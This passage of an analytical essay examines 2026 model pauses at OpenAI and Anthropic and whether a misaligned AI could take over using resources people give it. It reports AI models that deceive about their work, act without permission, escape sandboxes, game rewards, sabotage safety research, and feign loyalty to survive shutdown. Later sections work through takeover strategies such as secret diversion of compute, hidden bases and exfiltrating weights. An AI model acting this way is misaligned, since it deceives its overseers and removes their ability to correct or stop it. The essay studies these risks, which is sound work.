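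The two pauses covered slightly different work. Together they took up about 25 of the 73 days between 20 July and 1 October, which is a substantial interruption for a company in a race. Twenty-five days is about 7 per cent of a full year.

### The model OpenAI didn't release

On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October (Zeff 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). The article quotes no outside critics. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, gave two reasons on the record: the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

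Customers might not notice these faults for a while, and the model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks alone. A developer that cared only about the next quarter's sales might have released it. According to Yicai's *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级* (2026), Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the same day, claiming that it was over 30 per cent faster than the previous version at the same price per token. This gave OpenAI's customers another new product to try.

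OpenAI said it would focus on making future models safer and that it also expected them to be more capable. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after the report of the cancellation, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

A developer can keep using a model after cancelling its release. Exame, citing Axios interviews with more than two dozen people, describes a debate at both companies about keeping some future models in-house permanently. Some of the unreleased models were harder to control in internal tests. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a system in-house does not remove the risk. A misaligned system might even be better placed there than with a customer, since it would be closer to the model weights and to the training of its successors.

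### What Anthropic paused

In August, OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to have switched positions on slowing down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI was slowing down, while Anthropic said its most capable models needed no pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Anthropic had once promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind.

Anthropic had stopped more than this suggests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, disclosed that the company had suspended outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests. It had also suspended its higher-risk training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises, for several weeks. By then the tests and most of the training had resumed, with new software that blocks an agent's attempts to escape. Some environments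 were still awaiting human review.

At the end of August, selected partners still had access to Claude Mythos 5, which took most of the unauthorised actions in the British government's tests. They used it without its cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic was drafting rules for them.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay of 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced a longer delay. Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns patterns from a huge body of text and other data. Amodei wrote that the company wanted the time to protect its model weights and improve alignment. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety work. For a trial period, when a newly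 trained model advances Anthropic's capabilities, the company will wait 14 days before using it to help build a stronger one.

According to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*, Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had also postponed the general release of some advanced models that did not meet its standards, and limited its own use of one. Anthropic will extend the delay if its safety work is unfinished in January.

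The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* is scornful of the delay. It points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the training start, and that the company kept launching products, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September and new versions of Fable and Mythos in November. But it accepts that the schedule really changed, because Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October had already listed a delay of more than a month among its risks, and a false statement there could bring legal trouble.

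### Customers and investors

Anthropic earned more revenue from July to September than in the first half of the year. It disclosed its models' break-ins on 30 July, so two of those three months came after the news. Some customers may have left, but new business far outweighed any that was lost.

Investors were not deterred either. Anthropic's shares, which began trading on 19 November, rose about 7 per cent on the morning that Amodei's essay about slowing AI down made headlines, though Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy them that day. But Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell after investors read in the essay that Anthropic was replacing outside software with programs that Claude had helped to write.

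The figures for OpenAI are less reliable. On 29 September Axios reported, from unnamed sources, that its annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion, compared with just over $40 billion reported in mid-August. Growth of that size in under seven weeks would be extraordinary, and the two figures may not measure the same thing. Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report from the same day that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. OpenAI may not get the money, but seeking it at a higher valuation suggests that the company did not expect investors to flee.

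The four biggest investors in data centres trimmed their combined plans for 2026 between July and the end of October, but a cut that small could have many causes.

### Governments and calls to slow down

The official response was mild. Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that on 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection and competition regulator, confirmed an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so the disclosure can't have prompted it.

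A day earlier, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). Parliament was able to impose oversight on the East India Company in 1773 because the Company needed a loan. AI developers were raising money easily from private investors, so governments lacked that kind of leverage.

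Some of the pressure came from the developers' own leaders. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly, though he added that progress "will still seem fast". By November he wanted regulators to have the power to block training as well as releases. He also proposed that every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. That month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a limit on the most powerful systems until there were reliable ways to control them.

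Neither proposal would stop development. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while the United States seeks an agreement with China. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead. A six-week delay at one company is a small fraction of that time.

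### Does a new model inherit the fault?

One reading of these months is that oversight worked. Both companies noticed serious misconduct, stopped the activities that had allowed it, made repairs and carried on. On this reading, they had no more reason to close for good than an airline does after a fault grounds one of its planes. The cancelled release is the best support for this reading, because OpenAI gave up a finished product over faults its own staff had found.

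On the other reading, support was interrupted for particular models but never for AI development as a whole. The money, the data centres and the plan to build more capable systems remained in place, and successors soon took over the resources that the stopped models had used. Replacing a model is an adequate response if its successor is sound, but if the successor has the same fault, the developer is once again supporting a misaligned model.

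Anthropic has some evidence about how a fault could recur. Its researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organisations' systems and was willing to tamper with its own rewards. The same model before this training, and several that Anthropic sells, did not go nearly as far.

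A developer that withdraws a model but reuses the flawed environments it was trained in may teach the next model the same habits. Repairing the environments should help. In the spring, Anthropic pulled more than 10 per cent of the environments in its training mix until it could fix them. But it produced new ones faster than its checks could handle, and human reviewers sometimes dismissed warnings that turned out to be right.

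OpenAI's results are harder to interpret. It gave its models the hardest tasks from the test behind the Hugging Face attack, with a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of runs and Astra never did. The Next Web reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found almost the reverse. In the Institute's simulations, an early version of Astra with some safeguards off tampered, without being asked, with software that outside targets would install in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for Sol.

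The tests differed, and Astra's greater skill may have let it complete attacks that Sol could not. OpenAI also had the Hugging Face attack in mind when it prepared Astra, so it may have fixed that specific behaviour but not the general tendency. GPT-6.1 Astra then did worse than its predecessor at staying within its permissions, so the improvement did not hold even from one version to the next.

Outside testers could put each new model in situations that its developer had not prepared it for. If misconduct kept falling in these tests, the pauses would look like real repairs. A developer's own checks are weaker evidence, and Anthropic admitted in September that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It would also help to see what a developer does when a repair fails. OpenAI's pauses ended after days or weeks because it judged each time that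 it had fixed the problem, so they don't show how long it would stay stopped if it couldn't.

These incidents may also understate how firmly a host would react to something worse. The agents were trying to pass tests, and a sceptic can reasonably expect that people who found an AI system trying to take control of their company would stop for much longer than 11 days. But they would have to find it first. Barings kept sending Leeson money until the bank was ruined, because nobody in London knew about his misconduct.

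## Can a takeover be based in the economy it is aimed at?

Leeson had no way to make Barings keep paying him once it knew the truth, and a misaligned AI system would have the same problem with its developer. Some writers on AI risk think such a system could take over anyway, using resources that people had given it before they knew what it wanted. Their argument has four premises:

- People supply the system with compute, money and access because its work is useful.
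- They go on supplying it for as long as it seems loyal.
- The system can turn part of what it receives to its own ends.
- It can gather enough in this way to survive an open break, the point at which its hostile aims become evident and people try to cut it off.

There is little doubt that people give useful AI systems compute and tend to keep doing so while a system seems loyal. But they give it to whichever model is best at the time, and models don't last long. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days after news broke that it had dropped GPT-6.1. A misaligned model may have only months before its compute goes to a successor, so it would need to work fast or find a way to pass on its aims.

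AI agents have already diverted resources on a small scale, as in the attack on Hugging Face, but most of those agents made little effort to hide from people. To stay hidden for months, a system would have to spend most of its effort on the work its host expected.

The premise about surviving an open break has the least support, because no AI system is known to have survived one. In the closest example from 2026, keys on OpenAI's package server let later agents back in.

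### Karnofsky's headquarters

Karnofsky assumes that AI systems with human-level skills want to overthrow humanity and will cooperate to do it. He argues that people would already have done most of the work of making these systems numerous and putting them to use throughout the economy, because that is profitable. He expects the systems to mostly behave well until they have a chance to rise together, and compares them to a discontented population that avoids small, doomed revolts. Some systems would get caught misbehaving early on, but he doesn't expect this to make the world give up AI.

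Karnofsky thinks misaligned AI systems would need an "AI headquarters", a safe place for servers and factories. Without one, humans who recognised the threat could switch off or attack the few large sites where most copies were running. He suggests that human allies might own the headquarters on paper, or that the systems might use a company's own servers while making every copy appear to be doing the company's work.

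A headquarters on the company's servers would be much less secure than he implies. It would be safe only while the deception lasted, so it would not be an independent base. Property in an ally's name could outlast the developer's discovery of the plot, at least until the authorities traced it. Routine maintenance could also destroy a hidden headquarters, much as OpenAI's staff erased the agents' first message board by rebuilding a server.

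Karnofsky expects a successful headquarters to grow by trading with people. It might eventually become dangerous enough that governments would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries. Governments might see that it was accumulating resources and behaving badly without knowing how serious the threat was. Once the AIs were in open conflict with humans, he adds, people would struggle to get value from their own servers and robots, because they could not trust the AI systems running them.

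He also considers a more cautious world in which people run human-level AI on only a tiny share of the available chips. He doesn't think this would necessarily be safer, because a single escaped system could make money and have human allies rent the idle chips. The wider economy would then supply the system even though nobody had decided to deploy it.

Karnofsky concedes that the threat of shutdown would make things harder for the AI systems. He argues that they would overcome it mainly because of their numbers, which help only if the copies cooperate. One reader asked why systems with slightly different goals would cooperate. Karnofsky replied that there was no clear answer, but that similar training made cooperation reasonably likely.

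### Scenarios in which people build the base

In *What failure looks like* (2019), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes a takeover that needs no separate base. He argues that if training happens to produce a system that seeks influence, that system will probably score well, because good performance is a way to get influence. Developers might respond by giving more responsibility to systems that seem "nice and straightforward", but then seeming nice would be the best strategy for a system that seeks influence. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such systems, though he finds it very plausible that it would do so by default.

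At first these systems gain influence by providing useful services and sensible-looking advice. A few fail visibly: an automated company might disappear with its money, for example. People fix such failures, and if they do it well, they may never see a medium-sized disaster that would persuade them to take expensive precautions.

Eventually people depend on AI so heavily that they could not recover if many systems failed together. The systems then have more to gain from a breakdown than from continuing to behave as intended. Christiano expects the breakdown to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when people are least able to cope. He also describes a quieter version in which military leaders issue an order and find that the automated forces ignore it.

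The base in this scenario is the economy itself. Humans may know where the computers are but depend on them too much to switch them off. Christiano thinks that preventing this would take a large and costly effort to reduce people's dependence on AI, and that states that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. In a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he adds that people who deploy AI today often have to understand it quite well, but that AI may take over that job too. Few people might then be able to run things without AI.

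AI 2027, a scenario by Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, gives dates and details for a similar process. Researchers at a fictional developer called OpenBrain find that their newest model, Agent-4, does better at some safety research when they add random noise to it, which suggests it has been sabotaging the work. The safety staff want to stop using Agent-4 and bring back an older model. But the evidence is circumstantial, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

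Agent-4 then builds a successor loyal to Agent-4. By December 2027 this successor might be able to carry out a coup, but humans could probably still "pull the plug", so it waits and makes itself useful to officials. In 2028 the United States and China, each afraid of the other, set up special economic zones where AI directs the construction of factories. Investors put in trillions of dollars, and people who have lost their jobs to AI come to work there for high pay. By the end of that year the zones produce a million robots a month. *AI 2027* estimates that this robot economy would double in about a year on its own, and that trade with the human economy makes it grow faster. In 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone.

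In the AI 2027 scenario, people willingly build most of what the AI needs until it starts killing them. The summary says the AI has little trouble getting them to deploy it widely because "it's what the humans wanted to do anyways". Kokotajlo and his colleagues think the story would still make sense if the AI were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist.

*AI 2027* does not commit to this ending. It includes another in which OpenBrain goes back to a weaker model, brings in outside researchers and catches the misalignment. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) credits the scenario with predicting the rapid spread of coding agents in early 2026. That is some reason to take its view of the technology seriously, but it doesn't make the committee's vote more likely, because the vote is a guess about politics.

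The developers' behaviour in 2026 is mixed evidence about how such a vote would go. OpenAI gave up GPT-6.1 Astra and paused training over much smaller problems than OpenBrain's. But its pauses were short, and it did not face a government that feared losing a war.

### Indigenous allies and Indian bankers

Conquerors have often drawn much of their strength from the country they were conquering. In a discussion after his 2020 talk, Kokotajlo said that 98 per cent of Cortés's army were native allies. He gave no source, but if he is right, the 900 or so Spaniards who began the siege of Tenochtitlan in 1521 had about 44,000 native allies.

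These allies were not the people Cortés was attacking. One participant in the discussion pointed out that Mexico had many mutually hostile indigenous peoples, who often looked for outside help against the strongest power in the region. The Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Mexica, fought Cortés when he arrived and then joined him. They had joined him to fight the Mexica, so they had no reason to withdraw when he openly broke with the Mexica.

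The Tlaxcalans got favoured treatment after the war, but they became subjects of Spain. They had little warning of how far Spanish rule would go, because the Spaniards at first worked through local rulers and kept the existing tribute system. Spain took a very long time to govern Mexico more directly.

The Jagat Seths, the richest bankers in Bengal, backed the 1757 plot against the nawab of Bengal. Mir Jafar, one of the nawab's commanders, kept his troops out of the fighting at Plassey, and the East India Company made him nawab as a reward. It deposed him three years later. After 1765, the Company used Bengal's taxes to pay for an army of mostly Indian soldiers and to buy Indian goods that it had previously bought with silver from Britain.

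The soldiers' rebellion of 1857, a century after Plassey, is the closest thing in either conquest to suppliers cutting off a ruler who depended on them. But the rebels could withdraw only their own support. Many other Indian soldiers stayed loyal or joined the Company's side, and Britain sent its own troops.

In both Bengal and Mexico, the conquerors got help from people who had a quarrel with the current ruler and did not expect to be conquered next, so these cases are poor examples of a united society supplying its own conqueror. For an AI takeover to follow this pattern, some humans would have to think that helping the system would hurt only their rivals. In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese governments both make that mistake.

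### Military coups

A coup is a better test of whether a takeover can be based in its target, because the plotters use the state's own soldiers, weapons and barracks against its government. Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) assembled data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000. About half of them (238) succeeded, according to *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021).

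Good Authority's *anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains that Singh studied seven coup attempts in Ghana between 1967 and 1981 in detail, as well as the Soviet coup of 1991, to find out why some attempts succeed and others fail. In his view a coup is a coordination game, in which each person wants to do what everyone else is doing. Officers would rather not end up on the losing side or start a civil war, so they join the side they expect others to join. Plotters win by convincing officers that the coup has already succeeded. Singh rejects the idea that the better-armed or more popular side usually wins.

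The Soviet coup shows how a stronger side can lose. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach 2017) summarises Singh's account, in which the plotters had far more force than the supporters of Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president. But Yeltsin's side convinced the army and the public that soldiers were deserting the plotters in large numbers. The plotters lost confidence that their troops would obey and called off an attack on the parliament.

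Singh also found that coups led by generals succeed more often than those led by junior officers. Albrecht and his co-authors found a large gap in success rates between political insiders and outsiders in their own data on 477 attempts between 1950 and 2017.

| Who led the coup | Attempts | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Officers in the political elite, such as defence ministers and members of a ruling junta | 191 | 76.4% |
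| Other officers | 286 | 29% |

Rank did not decide which group an officer belonged to. Gamal Abdel Nasser was a colonel when he pushed aside General Naguib in Egypt in 1954, but he counts as an insider because he sat on the ruling junta. An AI system that advised a developer's executives or ran its security would be more like Nasser than like a junior officer with a few tanks.

These success rates don't give the odds of an AI takeover. A coup counts as a success in Albrecht and colleagues' data if the plotters hold power for ten days, whereas a takeover would have to last. Plotters also choose when and where to attempt a coup. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* reports Singh's finding that coups were more likely in poor countries, partly democratic countries, and countries with a record of successful coups. A rich country with firmly established institutions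 would be a harder target.

Reviewers have questioned Singh's explanation too. Sutton (2016), reviewing *Seizing Power*, finds the case studies convincing but notes that the statistics rest on only two patterns, the plotters' rank and the results of earlier coups. Generals might win more often because they command more troops, which would fit the older theory that force decides coups. Orbach complains that seven of the eight detailed cases come from Ghana and that Singh dismisses the importance of ideology and civilians. In Japan in 1936, some senior generals sympathised with a revolt by junior officers until the emperor ordered the army to crush it. In Turkey in 2016, plotters seized a major television station and announced their victory, as plotters should under Singh's theory, but they lost after the president reached the public through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded their tanks.

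Coups still show that a government can lose control of an institution it funds, equips and has the legal right to command. The government's power to withdraw support is of little use if the people who would have to cut it off are waiting to see who wins.

The incentives would be different in an AI takeover, though. An officer who joins a successful coup can expect to keep his job and perhaps get a better one, but a person who knew that an AI system meant to take control from everyone would have much less to gain by joining it. One of Karnofsky's readers made a similar point about his comparison with civil wars, arguing that they divide people with competing interests, whereas an AI takeover would be bad for nearly everyone. Officers' habit of joining the likely winner therefore matters for AI mainly if people misunderstand what they are joining, or if the "officers" are themselves AI systems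 that the government relies on to carry out its orders.

### Support that people can take back

A misaligned system can use resources that its host is able to withdraw only until the host withdraws them, which is the main weakness in the argument that an economy could serve as the base for its own defeat. Until the system breaks with its host, it has access to a great deal but must use nearly all of it for the host. After that, it can pursue its own goals only with the resources the host can't reach.

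Suppose a misaligned system has 100,000 copies and its host can switch off 99 per cent of them. If the copies pretend to be loyal but spend 1 per cent of their time on their own aims, they do the work of 1,000 full-time copies. If they openly turn against the host, the 1,000 that survive can spend all their time on those aims. The system then has no more labour for its own purposes than it had before, and it has lost the advantage of secrecy.

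The AI could do more in secret if it took more risk. If it spent 10 per cent of its time on secret work, it would have the equivalent of 10,000 full-time copies, but the host would pay about 11 per cent more for the same amount of useful work, which somebody might notice when comparing it with another model.

The surviving copies could also try to multiply. Suppose their number doubled every seven months, as fast as the largest AI data centres have grown.

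| Share the host can switch off | Copies left | Doublings needed to reach 100,000 again | Time at one doubling every seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10,000 | 3.3 | 23 months |
| 99% | 1,000 | 6.6 | 47 months |
| 99.9% | 100 | 10 | 70 months |
| 100% | 0 | – | – |

A system in hiding would probably grow more slowly than this, because the companies that built those data centres had willing suppliers and nobody trying to stop them. But it might find ways to run more copies on the same chips, and might not need 100,000 copies to do serious damage.

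The assumption that 1,000 copies survive is also generous. Unless the system had gotten the model's weights out of the host's reach before the break, the host could switch off all 100,000 copies.

### If people are divided, dependent or slow

People who can switch a system off might not do it in time, because they might not agree that an open break has happened. OpenBrain's committee had the evidence, and the majority still decided that losing to China was the greater danger. The committee would have decided the other way if two members had changed their minds.

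Agreement is harder when several hosts have to act. Suppose ten companies each run 10,000 of the copies, and a takeover fails only if at least eight of them switch theirs off, which costs each company $1 billion in lost business. A company that expects fewer than seven others to act would expect to lose the money without stopping the takeover. One that expects eight or more to act might let them do it. Singh's officers were also trying to guess what everyone else would do, and the better-armed side sometimes lost as a result.

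A developer that runs every copy itself doesn't have this problem, since it can act alone. The reply based on division is therefore stronger when models from several companies are cooperating, or when copies run on hardware in countries that distrust each other.

Dependence could also make people hesitate to shut down a misaligned system. A company that switched off 99,000 copies would lose the work they were doing, and it might struggle to operate if they wrote its software or ran its security. But it could run an older model or a competitor's on the same chips, as OpenBrain's safety staff wanted to do. Dependence protects a misaligned system only if the replacements share its aims, are much worse at the work, or can't be trusted. That is why Christiano's scenario requires many systems to fail at once, and why Karnofsky's requires AI systems around the world to cooperate.

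A slow response is the easiest of these problems to fix in advance. For example, OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alarms means staff don't have to debate the matter during an emergency. Such a rule still needs a working monitor. If a misaligned system ran the monitor, just as Agent-4 handles much of OpenBrain's cybersecurity, the alarm might never sound.

So humans could fail to use their advantage, but the misaligned system would have to plan for the chance that they would. That chance is considerable today, because a developer acting alone can withdraw a model from most of its users and has other models to replace it. It would shrink if companies and armies came to rely on many AI systems that shared the same hidden aim.

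The system would also depend on people to provide electricity, spare parts and repairs for its 1,000 surviving copies until there was self-sufficient AI. Ajeya Cotra uses this term for AI systems and machines that could maintain and multiply themselves if every human were gone.

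## How long will AI systems depend on human labour?

People do physical work at every stage of keeping AI systems running, from mining quartz for chips to replacing failed fans in data centres. If that work stopped, some things would fail much sooner than others. Servers need constant electricity and cooling, whereas a data centre can lose a few chips a day for years before it runs out of them.

| Task | What people do now | How long AI systems might last if people stopped |
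|---|---|---|
| Keeping existing machines on | Run power stations, the grid and cooling equipment | Days or weeks on the grid, longer on solar panels |
| Replacing failed parts | Find faults, fit spares, make and deliver more | Months or years, depending on the stock of spares |
| Making new chips | Mine and refine materials, transport them, run and repair chip factories | Several years, until too many existing chips have failed |

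These times are rough guesses. The group AI Impacts estimates that a GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models, lasts about five to seven years. A data centre with 100,000 GPUs that each last six years needs about 17,000 new ones a year, or about 46 a day.

No major industry can yet run without people. Cotra points out in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that farm machines have made agriculture far more productive, but that everyone would still starve if all the farmers stopped working.

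### Cotra's and Lee's forecasts

In January 2026 Cotra proposed self-sufficient AI as a clearer milestone than "artificial general intelligence", which people define in many ways. The systems would have to keep copying themselves indefinitely without any humans, so her definition also covers the chips, power stations, factories and robots they would need.

To keep running, the systems would have to maintain, repair and eventually replace everything they ran on. To multiply, they could at first make their software more efficient so that more copies could run on the same chips. Later they would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch circuits into them, and build new data centres and power sources. They would also have to cope with shortages, solar storms and pollution from their own industry.

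An AI system that knew how to run a power station with robots would still depend on humans for electricity if they had kept that job and nobody had built the robots. Cotra expects any gap between AI systems being able to replace human workers and actually replacing them to be short, because AI companies and their suppliers would race to automate as soon as they could. She doubts that regulation, custom or physical bottlenecks would delay this by more than a couple of years.

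She thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten, by early 2036. In a later post she described the path she expects. Within a couple of years, AI systems might barely be able to do AI research without people. After another couple of years they would matter more to that research than human researchers, and a year later humans would only slow it down. The resulting systems could learn mining or electrical engineering from far less data than today's systems need, so most of the remaining work would be building enough robots.

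Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, thinks this is much too early. Cotra and Lee debated the question with the editor Clara Collier in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* Lee's median forecast for self-sufficient AI is 50 years. He gives it less than a 10 per cent chance of arriving within 20 years, and a 10 to 20 per cent chance of never arriving.

Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype humanoid robot with all the physical abilities of a person to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable ones. He has seen working robots spread slowly before. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where a company called Starship was delivering lunches with small wheeled robots. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. Starship is now far bigger, but its robots are still rare in most places. Waymo's driverless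 taxis also work, but Lee expects them to need years more to replace most taxis.

Delivery robots earn thin margins and driverless taxis need regulators' approval, so neither closely resembles an industry with as much money and urgency as AI. Cotra suggests that AI companies could buy or build their own suppliers if existing ones were slow to automate. This seems more plausible for a chip designer than for every mine and power station the industry relies on.

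### Hands and repairs

Cotra and Lee disagree about why humanoid robots are not very useful yet. Cotra leans towards thinking their software is the main problem, as it was for self-driving cars. If she is right, better AI could make existing robots useful quite suddenly.

Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too, especially the hands. Robots can dance, because that is mostly physics, but picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right force. Human fingers have many touch sensors and can move in many ways. As Collier remembers it, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues in an essay that nobody has sensors good enough to record the signals that guide a human hand, so developers lack the data to train a robot on them. Others reply that robots could use different sensors, as some self-driving cars use lasers and radar to make up for what their cameras miss.

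Lee is more worried about durability. A person can work for decades, and a cut finger heals, whereas a prototype robot may cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days. He concedes that bad hands might matter less if the robots were cheap and reliable, since people could redesign machines to have bigger knobs.

Tesla's experience supports both of them. The company began making its humanoid robot, Optimus, on a production line in California in October 2026, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, wants to build 20,000 a week by the end of 2027, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026). *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Musk blamed hands, durability and AI for the wait for customer deliveries. The robot has about 10,000 parts, and Tesla considers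 the hand the hardest, partly because it needs durable custom gears (易, *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*, 2026). Tesla has not published how many robots it has made.

Robot hands are improving. The Chinese company AgiBot has produced over 15,000, and its latest model has touch sensors across its whole surface, according to City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share*. That is the manufacturer's own description, and it doesn't cover how long the hands last in daily use.

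### How many robots exist

Factories were using 5 million industrial robots in 2025, more than twice as many as seven years earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). They installed over 600,000 that year, 59 per cent of them in China. The federation, an industry body, forecasts 806,000 installations in 2029, which would be steady rather than explosive growth.

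Manufacturing employees still greatly outnumber industrial robots. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) gives a world average of 152 robots for every 10,000 employees, or about one for every 66. Singapore has one for every 11 or 12. These ratios don't measure how much of the work robots do, and a factory with very few employees can still depend completely on those employees.

Humanoid robots are much rarer. The federation counted about 7,000 sales worldwide for industrial and professional service use in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. Many of the buyers were research institutions, or companies that used the robots to collect training data. Carmakers were testing fewer than 100 per plant. In a statement in LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), the federation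 says that people often have to control the robots remotely, and attributes slow adoption to high maintenance costs and the lack of a strong business case.

Sales have since risen quickly, though estimates differ. For the first half of 2026, one research firm counted 19,100 humanoids worldwide and another counted over 22,000, nearly four times as many as a year earlier (ChinaTechNews, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China*, 2026). The head of a Chinese industry body claimed that China alone shipped more than 40,000 (廖, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, 2026). China expects to make over 100,000 in the whole year, according to Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*. Some of these robots are cheap models for homes and schools, which would be little use in a mine.

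Cotra asked Lee whether he would extrapolate the trend if output was doubling every year and everyone agreed that the robots' bodies were good enough. He said that growth in manufacturing is predictable once it has started, but that a robot whose elbow motor wears out in a week isn't worth buying. A robot's lifetime also determines how many are working at any one time. If output doubled every year from 100,000 in 2026, factories would make about 51 million humanoids in 2035.

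| How long each robot lasts | Robots working at the end of 2035 |
|---|---|
| 1 week | About 1 million |
| 1 year | 51 million |
| 5 years | 99 million |
| No limit | 102 million |

If robots last more than a year or so, their exact lifespan makes little difference to the total, because most of them would be new. Durability has more effect on whether the doublings happen at all, since customers would stop buying robots that kept breaking. Nine doublings in nine years is also a lot to assume, given that the stock of ordinary factory robots took about seven years to double once.

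Lee expects companies to prefer specialised machines to humanoids anyway. A robot arm bolted to the floor is cheaper and easier to repair, and a company can hire a person to bring it the parts. This arrangement could automate 95 to 99 per cent of a job and leave the rest to a human. Commercial pressure would then produce a highly automated economy that stopped just short of self-sufficiency, because automating the last step would cost more than it saved. Lee would therefore take a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even ones with mediocre hands, as an early sign that he had been wrong.

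By that test, the growth in 2026 is some evidence for Cotra's view. It would be stronger evidence if more of the robots had been doing paid work without a person operating them.

### Unwritten knowledge in chip factories

Most concern about chips centres on TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes advanced chips for many of the firms that design them. Lee imagines that everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because thousands of specialists know things nobody has written down, such as which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong.

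Cotra has two answers. Developers would train AI systems on these specialists' work beforehand, because replacing them would be profitable. The systems might also be such good learners that they could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Lee questioned how profitable it would be to automate a chip factory. It would save some salaries, but he doubted that it would make the machines run much faster, and he assumed that companies had already automated most routine tasks. The remaining staff are there partly to fix unexpected faults, including at night. Collier pointed out that American attempts to bring chip production home keep running short of trained people. Cotra added that AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can make, so whoever could build and staff new factories faster would earn a great deal. Lee agreed that new factories would be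 valuable, but he did not think physical labour limited them. He suggested that the limit might be Taiwanese expertise, which is as hard to transfer to machines as it is to factories in Arizona.

In his thought experiment, the specialists vanish overnight. If automation came gradually, AI systems could learn from the specialists while they were still at work, and could ask them when something broke. Unwritten knowledge is therefore a bigger obstacle to a system that breaks with humans early than to one that waits for humans to automate their own factories.

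Collier also asked about the suppliers further up the chain. A chip factory depends on thousands of obscure parts and chemicals, and few companies would bother to train an AI system for each one. Cotra's answer relies on her answer about robots, because she expects general-purpose robots to fill these gaps, just as one language model now does many kinds of writing and coding that nobody automated separately.

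### A route without robots

Far more capable AI might not need to replicate the human economy at all. Cotra can imagine AI systems in a data centre directing people and robots in biology laboratories to produce tiny, partly biological machines that could copy themselves. In her January post, she describes machines like bacteria that might reproduce within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen. She finds it hard to justify giving this scenario a very low probability, which is one reason her forecast is so early.

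Lee does not rule it out. He compares the problem to flight. Airliners outperform birds in some ways, but engineers are nowhere near building a machine that has a bird's energy efficiency and can land on a branch. Living tissue repairs itself, unlike steel and plastic, and developing technology to match it might take decades even with a lot of intelligent AI working on it.

There is much less evidence about this route than about robots. Bacteria prove that such machines are physically possible, but not that a designer could develop them quickly. Development would require laboratory experiments, which take time, and an AI system would need human staff for the early ones.

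### Would killing everyone cut off the AI system too?

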